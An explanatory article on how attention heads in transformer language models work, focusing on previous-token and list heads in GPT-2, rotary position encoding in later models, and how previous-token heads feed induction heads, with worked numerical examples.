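# Attention heads that look at the previous word or at list items, and what attention patterns reveal about language models

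## How an attention head works and how its pattern is read

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. The prediction often depends on words some way back, and attention heads are the components that carry information forward from those words. Each head uses a table of weights, called the attention pattern, which gives how much each position in the text draws on each earlier position.

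In some heads of trained models, the table has a pattern that a person can recognise at a glance. One head draws almost entirely on the previous word, another on the items of a comma-separated list, and many on the first word of the text. Such a pattern suggests what the head does, but experiments are needed to determine whether the head really does it and whether the model's predictions depend on it.

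### Tokens and the residual stream

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Language models of the GPT family keep the half of that design that produces text one step at a time. They read text as a sequence of tokens, each of which may be a word, a punctuation mark or a fragment of a word. For example, the name Ralph is typically one token when a space precedes it and two tokens, "R" and "alph", otherwise (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021).

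GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 heads in all. Each token position has a vector of 768 numbers, which starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token and one for its position in the text. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it.

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, call this running vector the residual stream. It carries information between layers but does no processing itself. Whatever one component adds stays there for later ones unless one of them removes it. Each layer consists of attention heads followed by a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network processes each position separately, so only the heads move information from one position to another.

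### Queries, keys and values

At each position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three short vectors, called the query, key and value. The query matches the keys of some positions better than others. The value holds the content that the head passes on. Vaswani and colleagues set the width of these vectors to the model's width divided by the number of heads, which gives 768 / 12 = 64 for GPT-2 small.

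Suppose the head is working at position i and can read from position j. It multiplies the query at i with the key at j, number by number, and adds up the 64 products. This sum, the dot product, is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The head divides it by √64 = 8 to get the attention score. A function called the softmax then turns all the scores for position i into weights: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. Last, the head adds up the value vectors in proportion to their weights. For all positions at once, with one query, key or value per row of the matrices Q, K and V, and with d for the width of the head:

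softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large. If the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so its typical size is √d, or 8 when d is 64. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that dot products this large push the softmax into a region where small changes in the scores barely change its output, so the model gets almost no gradient to learn from.

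GPT-2 also needs a causal mask, which stops each position from attending to later ones. The model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it, and it wouldn't learn to do this if a position could attend to the token it has to predict. The mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, those positions get zero weight. BERT, a 2018 model that learns by filling in missing words, has no such mask, so its heads can attend in both directions.

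In an example with made-up numbers, the text is the four tokens "pink , white and", and the head is working at "and". Its scaled scores for "pink", the comma, "white" and "and" itself are 2, 0, 2 and −1. Raising e to these powers gives 7.39, 1, 7.39 and 0.37, which add up to 16.15. Dividing each by that total gives weights of about 0.46, 0.06, 0.46 and 0.02. The head's result at "and" is therefore mostly an equal blend of the value vectors of the two colour words. The model uses that result, along with everything else in the stream at "and", to predict the next token.

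The weights depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to all four scores would leave the weights unchanged, while the gap of 2 between "pink" and the comma makes one weight e², or about 7.4, times the other. Because each row of weights must sum to one, a head always assigns its full weight somewhere in the text, even when nothing matches.

### Heatmaps and line drawings

A heatmap shows the pattern as a grid, with a row for each token that does the reading and a column for each token it reads from. Darker cells mean larger weights. With invented scores for the other three rows too, the grid for the example has these values:

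| Reading token | pink | , | white | and |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pink | 1.00 | | | |
| , | 0.73 | 0.27 | | |
| white | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 | |
| and | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.02 |

The triangle is blank because of the causal mask. The top row is 1.00 in every head because the first token can read only from itself. The bottom row has two dark cells, under "pink" and "white", and two pale ones. A previous-word head instead has a dark stripe just below the main diagonal. A head that attends to the first word has a dark left-hand column and few other dark cells.

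A line drawing shows the same numbers with two copies of the text in side-by-side columns. The reading tokens are on the left and the tokens they read from are on the right. A stronger line between two tokens means a larger weight. The "and" on the left has strong lines to "pink" and "white" on the right, a faint line to the comma, and a barely visible line to "and". A previous-word head produces parallel lines that each rise by one token from left to right. Attention to the first word produces lines that converge at the top of the right column.

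In this example, "Pink" is both a list item and the first token of the text, and a viewer can't tell from the grid which of these facts explains its weight of 0.46. Real patterns contain the same kind of ambiguity. A longer text with the list in the middle would separate the two explanations.

### Jesse Vig's three patterns

Researchers were drawing attention heatmaps for older kinds of network by 2015. In 2017, Llion Jones, one of the transformer's inventors, wrote a tool that draws the transformer's attention as lines. Jesse Vig of the Palo Alto Research Center adapted that tool to GPT-2 and BERT in 2019 and published the result as BertViz. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019) describes its three displays: the line drawing for chosen heads of one layer, a page of thumbnails covering every layer and head, and a "neuron view" that shows the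 query and key vectors used to compute each weight.

The three patterns appear together in Vig's *OpenAI GPT-2* (2019), a popular article written for the website Towards Data Science. TOPBOTS republished it on 23 April. OpenAI had announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, out of concern about misuse. It released a version with 117 million parameters, which was the one Vig could examine.

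The article shows one head that focuses all its attention on the previous word. Vig found this reasonable, since adjacent words are often the most relevant for predicting the next one, and compared it to older n-gram models, which predict from only the last few words. GPT-2 small has more than one such head. Vig's paper on the tool points to head 2.2 (layer 2, head 2, both counted from zero), and *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) shows head 4.11.

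Vig found the list pattern by giving GPT-2 a Dr. Seuss passage ending "Her gown with the dots that are pink, white and", which the model continued with "blue". The book has "red", so the model was not just reciting. In the accompanying picture, attention from "and" goes to "pink" and "white". Vig first wrote that the choice of a colour was "perhaps" due to a pattern that "seems to recognize comma-separated lists", but the next sentence says without hedging that the model "knew" to pick a word of the same type as the earlier items. The paper on the tool places a head with this pattern at 8.6 and reports similar behaviour on other inputs.

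Many of the thumbnails showed almost all attention on the first word. Vig called this the null pattern and took it to mean that the head had not detected the linguistic phenomenon it responds to. Vig and Belinkov then measured the pattern on sentences from English Wikipedia and found that 57% of attention went to the first token on average, and more than 97% in some heads. They considered attention to the first token uninformative and excluded it from their other statistics.

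These observations involved no intervention in the model, though Vig did vary the input. In a made-up biography of "Jesse Vig", one head attended to the surname when the text introduced the man's father, James, but almost ignored it when James was a colleague instead. This is decent evidence about what triggers the pattern. It does not establish that the head contributed to the prediction, because another component could have supplied the surname, or the colour, while the head's attention to the same words had no effect. Vig's paper leaves both tests of attention's influence on predictions and tools for modifying attention for future work. Vig's follow-up, *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019), acknowledges that attention may be of limited value for explaining individual predictions.

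### Where a head looks and what it copies

A heatmap also leaves out half of what a head does, since it shows the positions a head reads from and nothing about what the head takes from them. Elhage and colleagues made the division precise by regrouping the head's matrices. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the result in a compact form. Let x_i be the residual stream at position i, as a row of numbers; let W_Q, W_K and W_V be the matrices that produce queries, keys and values; and let W_O be the output matrix, which expands the head's 64-number result back to the 768 numbers of the stream. Then, leaving aside small bias terms:

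score(i, j) = x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ / √d

output(i) = Σ_j weight(i, j) · x_j W_V W_O

W_Q and W_K occur only as a product, and so do W_V and W_O. The product W_Q W_Kᵀ is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. W_V W_O is the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from an attended token and how it writes this into the stream. Each product is a 768 by 768 matrix, but it passes through only 64 dimensions, so a head can compare or carry only a small part of what the stream contains.

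In the "pink , white and" example, the QK circuit produces the weights of 0.46. With those weights, the OV circuit might write the identity of the two words into the stream at "and", or only the fact that they are colours, or almost nothing, and the heatmap would be the same in each case. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues often draw a corrected heatmap that multiplies each weight by the length of the value vector at that position. When nothing matches, heads tend to attend to a default token. The value vector there is small, so the token's dark column becomes lighter in the corrected heatmap.

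This division limits what a single head can do. Elhage and colleagues trained very small transformers, with one layer of heads and no feed-forward network, and found heads that raised the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The same heads also had to raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at", because the OV circuit copies the same information from "keep" whether "in" or "at" is attending to it.

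### Ablation and patching

To learn whether a prediction depends on a head, researchers interfere with the head and run the model again. In an ablation, they remove the head's output or replace it with something neutral. Ferrando and colleagues list the usual replacements: a vector of zeros, the average of the head's output over many texts, or its output on one other text. Zeros are the simplest choice, but later layers never received an all-zero output from a head during training, so part of any damage may come from the unusual input rather than the lost information. Averages and outputs from real texts stay closer to what the model normally computes.

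Patching copies an internal value from one run of the model into another. For the list example, one could run GPT-2 on "pink, white and" and on "cats, dogs and", then repeat the first run with the head's output at "and" taken from the second. If the model now predicts an animal instead of a colour, the head's output carries information about the category. Patching from the first run into the second tests whether the head's output is enough to restore the original prediction. A finer version, path patching, replaces only what a head sends to one particular later component.

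A small effect from ablating a head is harder to interpret than a large one, because the head may contribute little or other components may replace what it contributed. Early experiments found that transformers can lose a significant fraction of their heads with little harm to performance, and later components sometimes compensate for an ablated head within the same run.

### How heads build on one another

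A head in a later layer reads a residual stream that already includes the output of earlier heads. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and distinguish three forms, depending on which of the later head's vectors the earlier output affects. In Q-composition it changes the queries, and in K-composition it changes the keys. Both affect where the later head attends. In V-composition it changes the values, which affects the information the later head carries. The best-known case is a K-composition in which a previous-word head adds information about the preceding token to each position, and a later head uses that information to continue repeated text.

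With V-composition, two heads can act as one. If a head in layer 3 copies from the previous token and a head in layer 5 does the same, the second can copy information from two tokens back, although neither head's heatmap shows a weight at that distance. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, and they suggest V-composition as a possible reason. V-composition also makes any pattern in a deep layer harder to read. For example, attention from "and" to "white" may fetch information that an earlier head moved to "white" from "pink".

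We can estimate how strongly two heads compose from their weights by multiplying the earlier head's OV matrix with the relevant matrix of the later head, then comparing the size of the product with the sizes of the two matrices. This calculation is easy to get wrong. For example, a software bug introduced errors into the first composition diagram that Elhage and colleagues published, and the corrected diagram showed more links between the two layers of their model.

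### Splitting an attention score

The residual stream at each position is a sum of several pieces, so the attention score between two positions expands into a sum of terms, one for each pairing of a piece from the reading position with a piece from the other position. Elhage and colleagues use this expansion to separate what the tokens contribute from what earlier heads contribute, on both the query side and the key side.

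The pieces can also be features, directions in the stream that correspond to recognisable properties of the text. Suppose that the stream at "and" contains the features "conjunction" and "inside a list of colours", and the stream at "pink" contains "colour word" and "first token of the text". The score of 2 might then divide as follows (the numbers are again invented):

| Feature at "and" | "pink": colour word | "pink": first token |
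|---|---|---|
| conjunction | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| inside a list of colours | 1.6 | 0.1 |

On these numbers, "pink" gets its weight from being a colour and hardly at all from coming first. The heatmap could not show this.

Vig's neuron view was an early form of the same idea. It shows the 64 products that add up to each dot product. For head 8.6, Vig and Belinkov marked a few that push attention towards list items and one that pushes it towards the first token. But the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. Rotating all queries and keys together would change the products without changing any score, so finding a coordinate with a clear meaning is partly luck. Features avoid this problem if researchers have found the right ones.

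The number of pairs grows quickly with depth. At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the stream is the sum of a token vector, a position vector, 96 head outputs and 8 feed-forward outputs. That makes 106 pieces on each side and 11,236 pairs for a single score, even without breaking the pieces down into features. Each layer also rescales the stream before reading it, so the split is exact only if one treats the scaling factor as fixed. Many of the terms don't matter, because a term that is equally large for every token in the row cancels in the softmax. To explain why "and" attends to "pink" and not to the comma, one needs the pairs whose terms differ between those two tokens.

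## How GPT-2's previous-token head finds the preceding word

In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 attends to the previous token in almost any text. Vig and Belinkov scored each head's variability from 0 to 1, based on how much its weights at the same positions differ on average from sentence to sentence. A head that responds to content has a high score, because nouns and commas fall in different places in different sentences. Head 4.11 had the lowest score of all the heads, 0.004.

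Vig and Belinkov measured the share of each head's attention that connects grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The same head, 4.11, had the highest share, 42%, but this was a by-product of word order. In their Wikipedia sentences, the previous token was grammatically related to the current one 42% of the time, so a head that always attends one token back gets 42% without responding to grammar.

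Adam Yedidia tested the previous-token heads of GPT-2 small and found that head 4.11 mostly doesn't work by matching each individual position to the one before it. In that method, an obvious one given the learned position vectors, the query at position 57 would match the key at position 56, the query at position 58 would match the key at position 57, and so on.

### Blurring the position vectors

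GPT-2 small has 1,024 position vectors, one for each position in the longest text it can read. Plotted along the three directions in which they vary most, they form a helix, so neighbouring positions have similar vectors. Yedidia replaced the vectors in each group of ten consecutive positions with the group's average, so a head that relied on matching exact positions could no longer tell the previous token from the others in its group.

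The pattern of head 4.11 hardly changed, nor did those of heads 2.2 and 3.3, which also favour the previous token. A quick look at all 144 patterns suggested that the averaging mainly affected heads 0.4 and 0.7. On a prompt that leads GPT-2 to repeat a chosen word, the model still gave that word a probability above 99%. Performance started to break down only when the averaging used groups of about 50 or 100 positions. GPT-2 therefore needs the learned vectors for rough position but gets precise position from somewhere else.

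The causal mask can provide the information needed to distinguish positions that share the same blurred position vector, such as 13 and 14. Suppose an early head spreads its attention evenly over every token the mask allows. At position 13, it averages ten copies of the first group's vector and three of the second's, so the second group makes up 3/13 of the average, or 23%. At position 14, the share is 4/14, or 29%. The head's output therefore differs between the two positions, and later heads can read that difference from the residual stream.

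To isolate the position information, Yedidia gave GPT-2 a text of one token repeated 1,024 times, so that any difference between positions in the residual stream reflects position alone. After layer 0, these differences still form a helix, which is almost the same whichever token is repeated. Its directions are within 8 to 10 degrees of those of the helix formed by the learned position vectors, but its shape is clearly different. Heads in layers 2 and 3 therefore read position from vectors that earlier layers have changed.

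Yedidia also tested whether 4.11 depends on attention in earlier layers. In layers 0 to 3, the test prevented every fifth position from attending to the position just before it but left the learned position vectors intact. This disrupted 4.11's pattern, so the head must use something that earlier heads read from the previous token. The test doesn't show which earlier heads matter, because it affected all 48 heads in those layers, including the heads that spread their attention evenly and the early previous-token heads.

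### A rising score and a penalty

Heads 2.2 and 3.3 find the previous token by combining simple steps. Before the mask applies, their attention scores rise with position near the current token. The current token is an exception, because the heads give lower scores to tokens that match it. The mask then removes every future token, which leaves the previous token with the highest score.

For example, suppose the head is working at position 5, its score rises by 2 with each position, and the penalty for the current token is 4 (all of these numbers are invented):

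| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (current) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising score | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Final score | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Attention weight | 0.2% | 1.4% | 10.5% | 77.4% | 10.5% |

Position 4 gets about 77% of the attention. Without the penalty, the current token would get 86% and position 4 would get 12%. Without the mask, position 6 would have the highest score, 12.

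The shape of the helix makes this method more reliable than pointing the query straight at the target position. Seen end-on, a helix is a circle. Suppose neighbouring positions are 0.1 radians apart on it. If the query points straight at the target, a token k steps away gets a score proportional to cos(0.1k), which is 1 for the target and 0.995 for its neighbours, a gap of only 0.005. If the query instead points along the curve, the score is proportional to sin(0.1k), which changes by about 0.1 from one token to the next, a gap 20 times larger. The larger gap helps because information about the tokens' content leaks into the directions in the residual stream that represent position, and it could easily swamp a gap of 0.005.

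The penalty also makes the previous token harder to find when a word occurs twice in a row. If position 4 holds the same token as position 5, position 4 also loses 4 points. Its score drops to 4 and its weight falls from 77% to 6%, while positions 3 and 5 get 44% each. Yedidia saw 4.11 have the same trouble with repeated tokens in the real model. A head that matched exact positions wouldn't have this problem, so the failure is good evidence for the penalty.

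### What head 4.11 adds

Head 4.11 has a clean stripe in its attention pattern, while the early heads have messy patterns. Its scores before the mask have a bright line just below the main diagonal, so the head raises the score of the previous token itself. They lack the early heads' dark line along the diagonal, where the current token's scores are.

A head can't find the preceding word from token content alone. It can easily raise or lower its attention to a token that matches the current one, but the content of two words doesn't show whether they are adjacent. Yedidia concluded that head 4.11 aggregates signals from earlier previous-token heads, including 1.0, 2.2, 2.4, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.7. All six have the dark diagonal. Q-composition is one way this could work. If the early heads copy some information from position 4 into the residual stream at position 5, head 4.11's query at position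 5 can contain that information and match the key at position 4. Several noisy heads that mostly agree would then give a clearer signal than any one of them.

A second averaging experiment supports this account. Yedidia averaged the rewritten position vectors in groups of ten at the layers where the heads read them. Doing this just before layer 2 badly damaged the attention pattern of head 2.2, but doing it just before layer 4 had little effect on head 4.11, which by then could rely on the output of the early heads.

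The account is based mostly on pictures of attention patterns, many of them 50-by-50 blocks from a single prompt. Yedidia didn't ablate the six heads one at a time to measure how much 4.11 depends on each. Some independent support comes from *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, the write-up of a two-week project. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a vector from a few features out of a large set. The author trained sparse autoencoders on the queries and keys of 4.11 and found that most features were active over a range of 10 to 20 positions. Nothing the author tried made the features sharper, including changing their number from 128 to 16,384, but together they reproduced the previous-token pattern very well. Head 2.2 gave similar results. This is roughly what one would expect if these heads have only a blurred representation of absolute position,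 although the author was unsure whether better training would have found sharper features.

### How many previous-token heads there are

In a heatmap, all the weights for one distance lie on the same diagonal. Yedidia ran many prompts through GPT-2 small and averaged the weights along each diagonal of each head. In 69 of the 144 heads, the diagonal for distance one had the highest average, which makes them previous-token heads in a loose sense. The definition is loose because distance one can have the highest average with only a small share of the total.

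Yedidia ranked the heads by comparing the highest diagonal average with the second highest. This compares the previous token with only one other distance, so it doesn't support Yedidia's conclusion that head 3.3 gives the previous token about twice as much attention as everything else combined, and that head 4.11 gives it about a hundred times as much. In the worked example above, position 4 gets 7.4 times the second-largest weight but only 3.4 times all the other weights combined.

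The difference grows with the length of the text. Suppose a token can attend to 100 positions and gives the previous one 100 times as much weight as the second-highest. If the other 99 weights are all equal, they add up to nearly as much as the previous token's weight, so its share is about 50%. If nearly all the remaining weight is on one position, the previous token's share is about 99%.

Vig and Belinkov's grammar score suggests that the true share for head 4.11 is near the top of this range. The head scores 42%, the same as a head that put all its attention on the previous token would score. Words further apart are less likely to be grammatically related, so substantial attention to them would have lowered the score. However, the calculation excludes attention to the first token of the sentence, so 4.11 could give that token some attention without changing its score.

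### Matching exact positions

Other transformers use the direct method that head 4.11 does not use. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* describes head 0.3 of a two-layer model that has attention heads but no feed-forward networks. Since the head is in layer 0, it receives no input from earlier heads. The author ran the model with only its position vectors and then with only its token vectors. With position alone, the score peaked at the previous token, and the softmax put practically all the attention there. The current token and the token two back had the next-highest scores, which were about equal.

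Adding the token vectors blurred this peak. In the write-up's example, the head then split most of its attention between the previous token and a special token at the start of the text, with about 7% each for the current token and the token two back. The autoencoder project found that almost every query or key feature in this head corresponds to a single position, and that the query feature for position 40 matches the key feature for position 39. So the same heatmap stripe can come from exact position matching in one model and from the mask and a penalty in another.

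Exact matching also appears in a mathematical proof. Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, showed that a transformer can exactly reproduce any n-gram model, which predicts the next word from the previous n − 1 words. Their construction uses n − 1 heads in one layer, each of which attends to one fixed distance. The head for distance h has this query at position t and this key at position j:

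query(t) = (√(1/t), √(1 − 1/t))

key(j) = (√(1/(j + h)), √(1 − 1/(j + h)))

Both vectors have length 1, so their dot product reaches its maximum of 1 only when they are identical, which happens when j = t − h. With h = 1, this is a perfect previous-token head.

The construction depends on hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest score, however small its lead. At position 100, the previous token scores 1 and the token two back scores about 0.99999987. A softmax would give them practically equal weight unless the model multiplied the scores by tens of millions. The query points straight at its target, and the scores are almost flat around the peak for the same reason as on the helix.

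Svete and Cotterell don't expect trained models to use this mechanism. They give two other constructions for the same n-gram model. One uses n − 1 layers with one head each, and each layer copies information forward by one position. The other uses a single head in a single layer but needs more complicated processing afterwards. They therefore argue that there is no standard way to tell whether a transformer has learned an n-gram model by checking which positions its individual heads attend to.

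### Rotary position encoding

Many later language models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead of learned position vectors. RoPE puts position directly into the queries and keys. Each head divides its query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. A pair that turns by g radians per token has turned by 5g at position 5 and by 4g at position 4. The dot product of two arrows depends only on their lengths and the angle between them, so position affects it only through the difference between the two turns, which is g times the distance between the tokens.

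Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, write the score as a sum over all the pairs. In slightly different notation, with R(a) for a rotation by the angle a, and leaving out the division by √d:

score(i, j) = Σ_p q_i,p · R((j − i) g_p) k_j,p

g_p = 10,000^(−2(p − 1)/d)

Here q_i,p is pair p of the query at position i, k_j,p is pair p of the key at position j, and d is the width of the head. The fastest pair turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. Llama 3 uses 500,000 instead of 10,000, so its slowest pairs turn even more slowly.

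Barbero and colleagues show how one head can use these rotations to find the previous token. Every query starts as the same arrow, and every key starts as that arrow turned forward by one step. The query at position i then turns by i steps, and the key at position i − 1 turns by i − 1 steps. With its extra step, the key has also turned i steps in total, so the two line up exactly. The score for a token n positions back is s · cos((n − 1)g), where s is the square of the arrow's length and g is the angle of one step.

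With s = 10 and the fastest pair, the scores at position 5 are as follows:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (current) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −9.9 | −4.2 | 5.4 | 10 | 5.4 |

Position 4 gets 98% of the attention. With the slowest pair, the five scores would differ by less than a millionth and each position would get 20%. To single out one nearby token, the head needs pairs that turn noticeably from one token to the next.

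One fast pair isn't enough in a longer text. For the token seven steps back, the angle is 6 radians, just short of a full turn, so its score rises back to 9.6, almost as high as the previous token's. Other pairs can separate the two tokens. Gemma 7B has 128 pairs per head, and its second-fastest pair turns by about 0.93 radians per token. For the token seven steps back, this pair's cosine is 0.77, compared with 0.96 for the fastest pair. Because the pairs turn at different speeds, they all reach their maximum together only at distance one. Barbero and colleagues prove that, for a text of limited length, this design can bring the previous token's share arbitrarily close to 100% if the arrows are long enough.

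They also prove that a head with no position encoding can't find the preceding word on its own. Suppose a text has a start token followed by the same word twice. If the head uses only content, the two copies of the word have identical keys and get identical weights, so the first copy can never get more than half the attention. Head 4.11 also makes errors when words repeat. The proof covers only a head in isolation, so several layers of heads could still recover position using the mask, much as GPT-2's early heads appear to do.

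### Fast and slow rotations in trained models

Barbero and colleagues looked for this design in Google's Gemma 7B. They measured the average length of the arrows in each query and key pair on ten Shakespeare quotations. This length limits how much a pair can contribute to the score. In most heads the longest arrows belonged to slow pairs, but two of the 16 heads in the first layer had long arrows in the fastest pairs. One of them, head 8, attends to the previous token, and the other attends to the current token. Because head 8 is in the first layer, no earlier attention head could have prepared the information for it. In GPT-2, head 4.11 depends on several layers of preparation for a similar pattern.

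Another head in Gemma 7B uses both position and content. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token of the text. Its fast pairs are active, and Barbero and colleagues conclude that these pairs detect whether the apostrophe is exactly one step back. They suspect that a group of slow pairs handles the default attention to the first token. Slow pairs suit this task because their contribution barely changes with distance.

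Later work supports this division between fast and slow pairs. *AdaRoPE* (2026) uses Fourier analysis to show that a head needs slower rotations to cover a wider window of text, and treats a previous-token head as the case where the window is a single token. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) tested heads that retrieve facts from long texts. In models from the OLMo, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, zeroing the slow pairs of those heads made recall collapse, while zeroing the fast pairs did not.

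Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, call a head positional if its scores stay in place when the contents of the earlier positions are shuffled, and symbolic if its scores move with the contents. They prove that a head can be both only if it gives every earlier token the same score. To measure both behaviours, they gave models a prompt with 256 sentences about people's favourite colours and swapped blocks of it. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3, symbolic heads used slow pairs and positional heads used moderately fast ones. The fastest pairs were associated with nearly uniform attention, whereas in Gemma 7B they belonged to sharply focused heads.

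The two findings may be compatible. Urrutia and colleagues measured attention from the last token of the prompt, averaged over whole blocks of text. This is a coarse measure for a head that attends to a single neighbouring token, because most blocks would get almost no attention regardless of what was swapped.

### Removing the sense of direction

The length of a head's arrows in the fast pairs doesn't prove that the head needs those pairs to find the previous token. A more direct test is to change the rotations and see what happens. The formula for the idealised head shows how this can work:

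cos((n − 1)g) = cos(g) cos(ng) + sin(g) sin(ng)

The cosine term has the same value for a token n steps back and a token n steps ahead, so only the sine term distinguishes the two directions. Without the sine term, the fastest pair gives the current token a score of 0.54 and the previous token 0.29 (for s = 1), so the head no longer favours the previous token.

Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, removed the sine part from trained heads, one head at a time, in three rotary models. The measure was the loss, or prediction error, on random sequences that occur twice, because later heads need previous-token information to continue the second copy. In each model, the head whose change did the most damage was one of the two strongest previous-token heads:

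| Model | Head | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 5.2 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.26 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

In Pythia-410m, the peak in the scores at distance one also flattened. This is much stronger evidence than the lengths of the arrows. Li changed the other strong previous-token heads one at a time, which had almost no effect, possibly because several heads contribute to the same function.

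Li also measured how much each head's query-key matrix rotates vectors rather than stretching them, comparing three rotary models with four that represent position differently, including GPT-2. In each rotary model, the median rotation score of the five strongest previous-token heads was between the 79th and 89th percentile of all heads in the model. In the other four models, the medians were between the 14th and 26th percentile. A separation this complete would occur by chance one time in 35, the lowest probability possible when comparing three models with four.

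Li suggests that models with learned position vectors can attend to the previous token by matching the vectors of adjacent positions. This is unlikely to fully explain head 4.11, because in Yedidia's averaging experiment the head worked almost as well when ten adjacent positions had the same vector. The head does depend on direction, though. When Li removed the part of its query-key matrix that treats "before" and "after" differently, the loss on repeated sequences rose by about 50%.

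### How previous-token heads form

The developers of Pythia published copies of their models from many points in training, so Li could follow the heads as they formed. In both Pythia-410m and the smaller Pythia-160m, the head that became the main previous-token head showed no sign of that role at first. By training step 512 it gave 37% of its attention to the previous token, and by step 1,000 it gave 95%. The rotational structure of its weights appeared over the same steps. Before that, Li couldn't reliably tell from the weights which head would take on the role.

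Li then trained small two-layer models and penalised some of the ways they could build a previous-token head. The models had to continue sequences in which each token usually determines the next, with new rules for every sequence. Li trained each version five times. Models with learned positions normally solved the task after 600 steps, and rotary models after about 940.

Penalising the sine part in the rotary models delayed them by a factor of about 1.4. The models still formed a previous-token head, whose scores peaked at distance one even though they used only cosines. A head can add and subtract cosines of different frequencies to get a peak one token away in each direction, and the causal mask removes the peak at the next token.

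For the models with learned positions, Li penalised any difference between looking back and looking ahead. These models took about 1,740 steps, nearly three times as long as usual, and eventually learned to give high scores to nearby tokens on both sides and let the mask remove the later ones. So if altering a trained head damages the finished model, the model depends on that head's mechanism, but training could have produced a different one.

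In a related experiment on larger models, Barbero and colleagues trained versions of Gemma with 2 billion parameters, including one without rotation in the fastest quarter of the pairs. In that version, the fastest remaining pair turned by only about a tenth of a radian per token. Its perplexity on held-out Wiki text was 4.459, against 4.463 for the standard model (lower perplexity means better predictions). On a second dataset, of instructions and answers, it did slightly worse, with 6.468 against 6.443. The fastest rotations are useful to the previous-token head in Gemma 7B, but a model trained without them predicts text about as well as one trained with them.

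## How models use the previous word to copy repeated text

The later heads that continued the repeated sequences in Li's tests are called induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B.

### Two heads in sequence

After the text "Nadia Petrov arrived late. Nadia", "Petrov" is a good guess for the next word. In this example, the text has a special start token in front, and each word is one token. At the second "Nadia", a head can easily match the first "Nadia" because the two tokens are the same. But the surname is one position later, and nothing in the token "Petrov" shows that "Nadia" came before it.

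A model with two layers of heads can solve this by adding that information to "Petrov" first. A previous-token head in the first layer marks every token with the identity of the token before it, and an induction head in the second layer matches the current token against those marks:

| Circuit | What it does in this sentence |
|---|---|
| Previous-token head, QK | Makes "Petrov" attend to the position just before it |
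| Previous-token head, OV | Copies the identity of "Nadia" into the stream at "Petrov", as "the token before this one is Nadia" |
| Induction head, QK | Matches "this token is Nadia" at the second "Nadia" with the mark at "Petrov" |
| Induction head, OV | Copies the identity of "Petrov" to the second "Nadia", where it raises the probability of "Petrov" as the next token |

The induction head's QK circuit uses only the mark at "Petrov", and its OV circuit uses only the word itself. The same two heads therefore work for any two tokens, including tokens that never appeared together in training.

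This is the K-composition described earlier, and it appears as a single term in the attention score. Let e_j be the token vector at position j, and let M be the product W_V W_O of the previous-token head. If that head puts all its weight on the previous token, and we leave out the other heads, the stream after the first layer is:

x_j = e_j + e_(j−1) M

Both x_i and x_j now have two pieces, so the induction head's score for the pair expands into four terms. The term that produces induction is:

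e_i W_Q W_Kᵀ Mᵀ e_(j−1)ᵀ / √d

To score position j, an induction head compares the current token with the token before j. If a match adds 5 to the score of "Petrov" and all the other scores are zero, "Petrov" gets 96% of the attention.

### Evidence from a two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues found this circuit in a two-layer model that had only attention heads. The circuit's first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the token two positions back. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the induction heads helped predict the later pieces of names such as "Dursley" and "Potters".

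Ordinary text is a weak test for induction heads, because a simpler kind of head could produce the same predictions. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads seemed to copy. Such a head attends to an earlier token that often follows the current one in the training data, then raises that token's probability. It could predict "Potter" after "Harry" without using the order of the words in the prompt. To rule out this explanation, Elhage and colleagues gave the two-layer model a random series of tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one earlier. If the current token had not appeared before, they attended to the start token.

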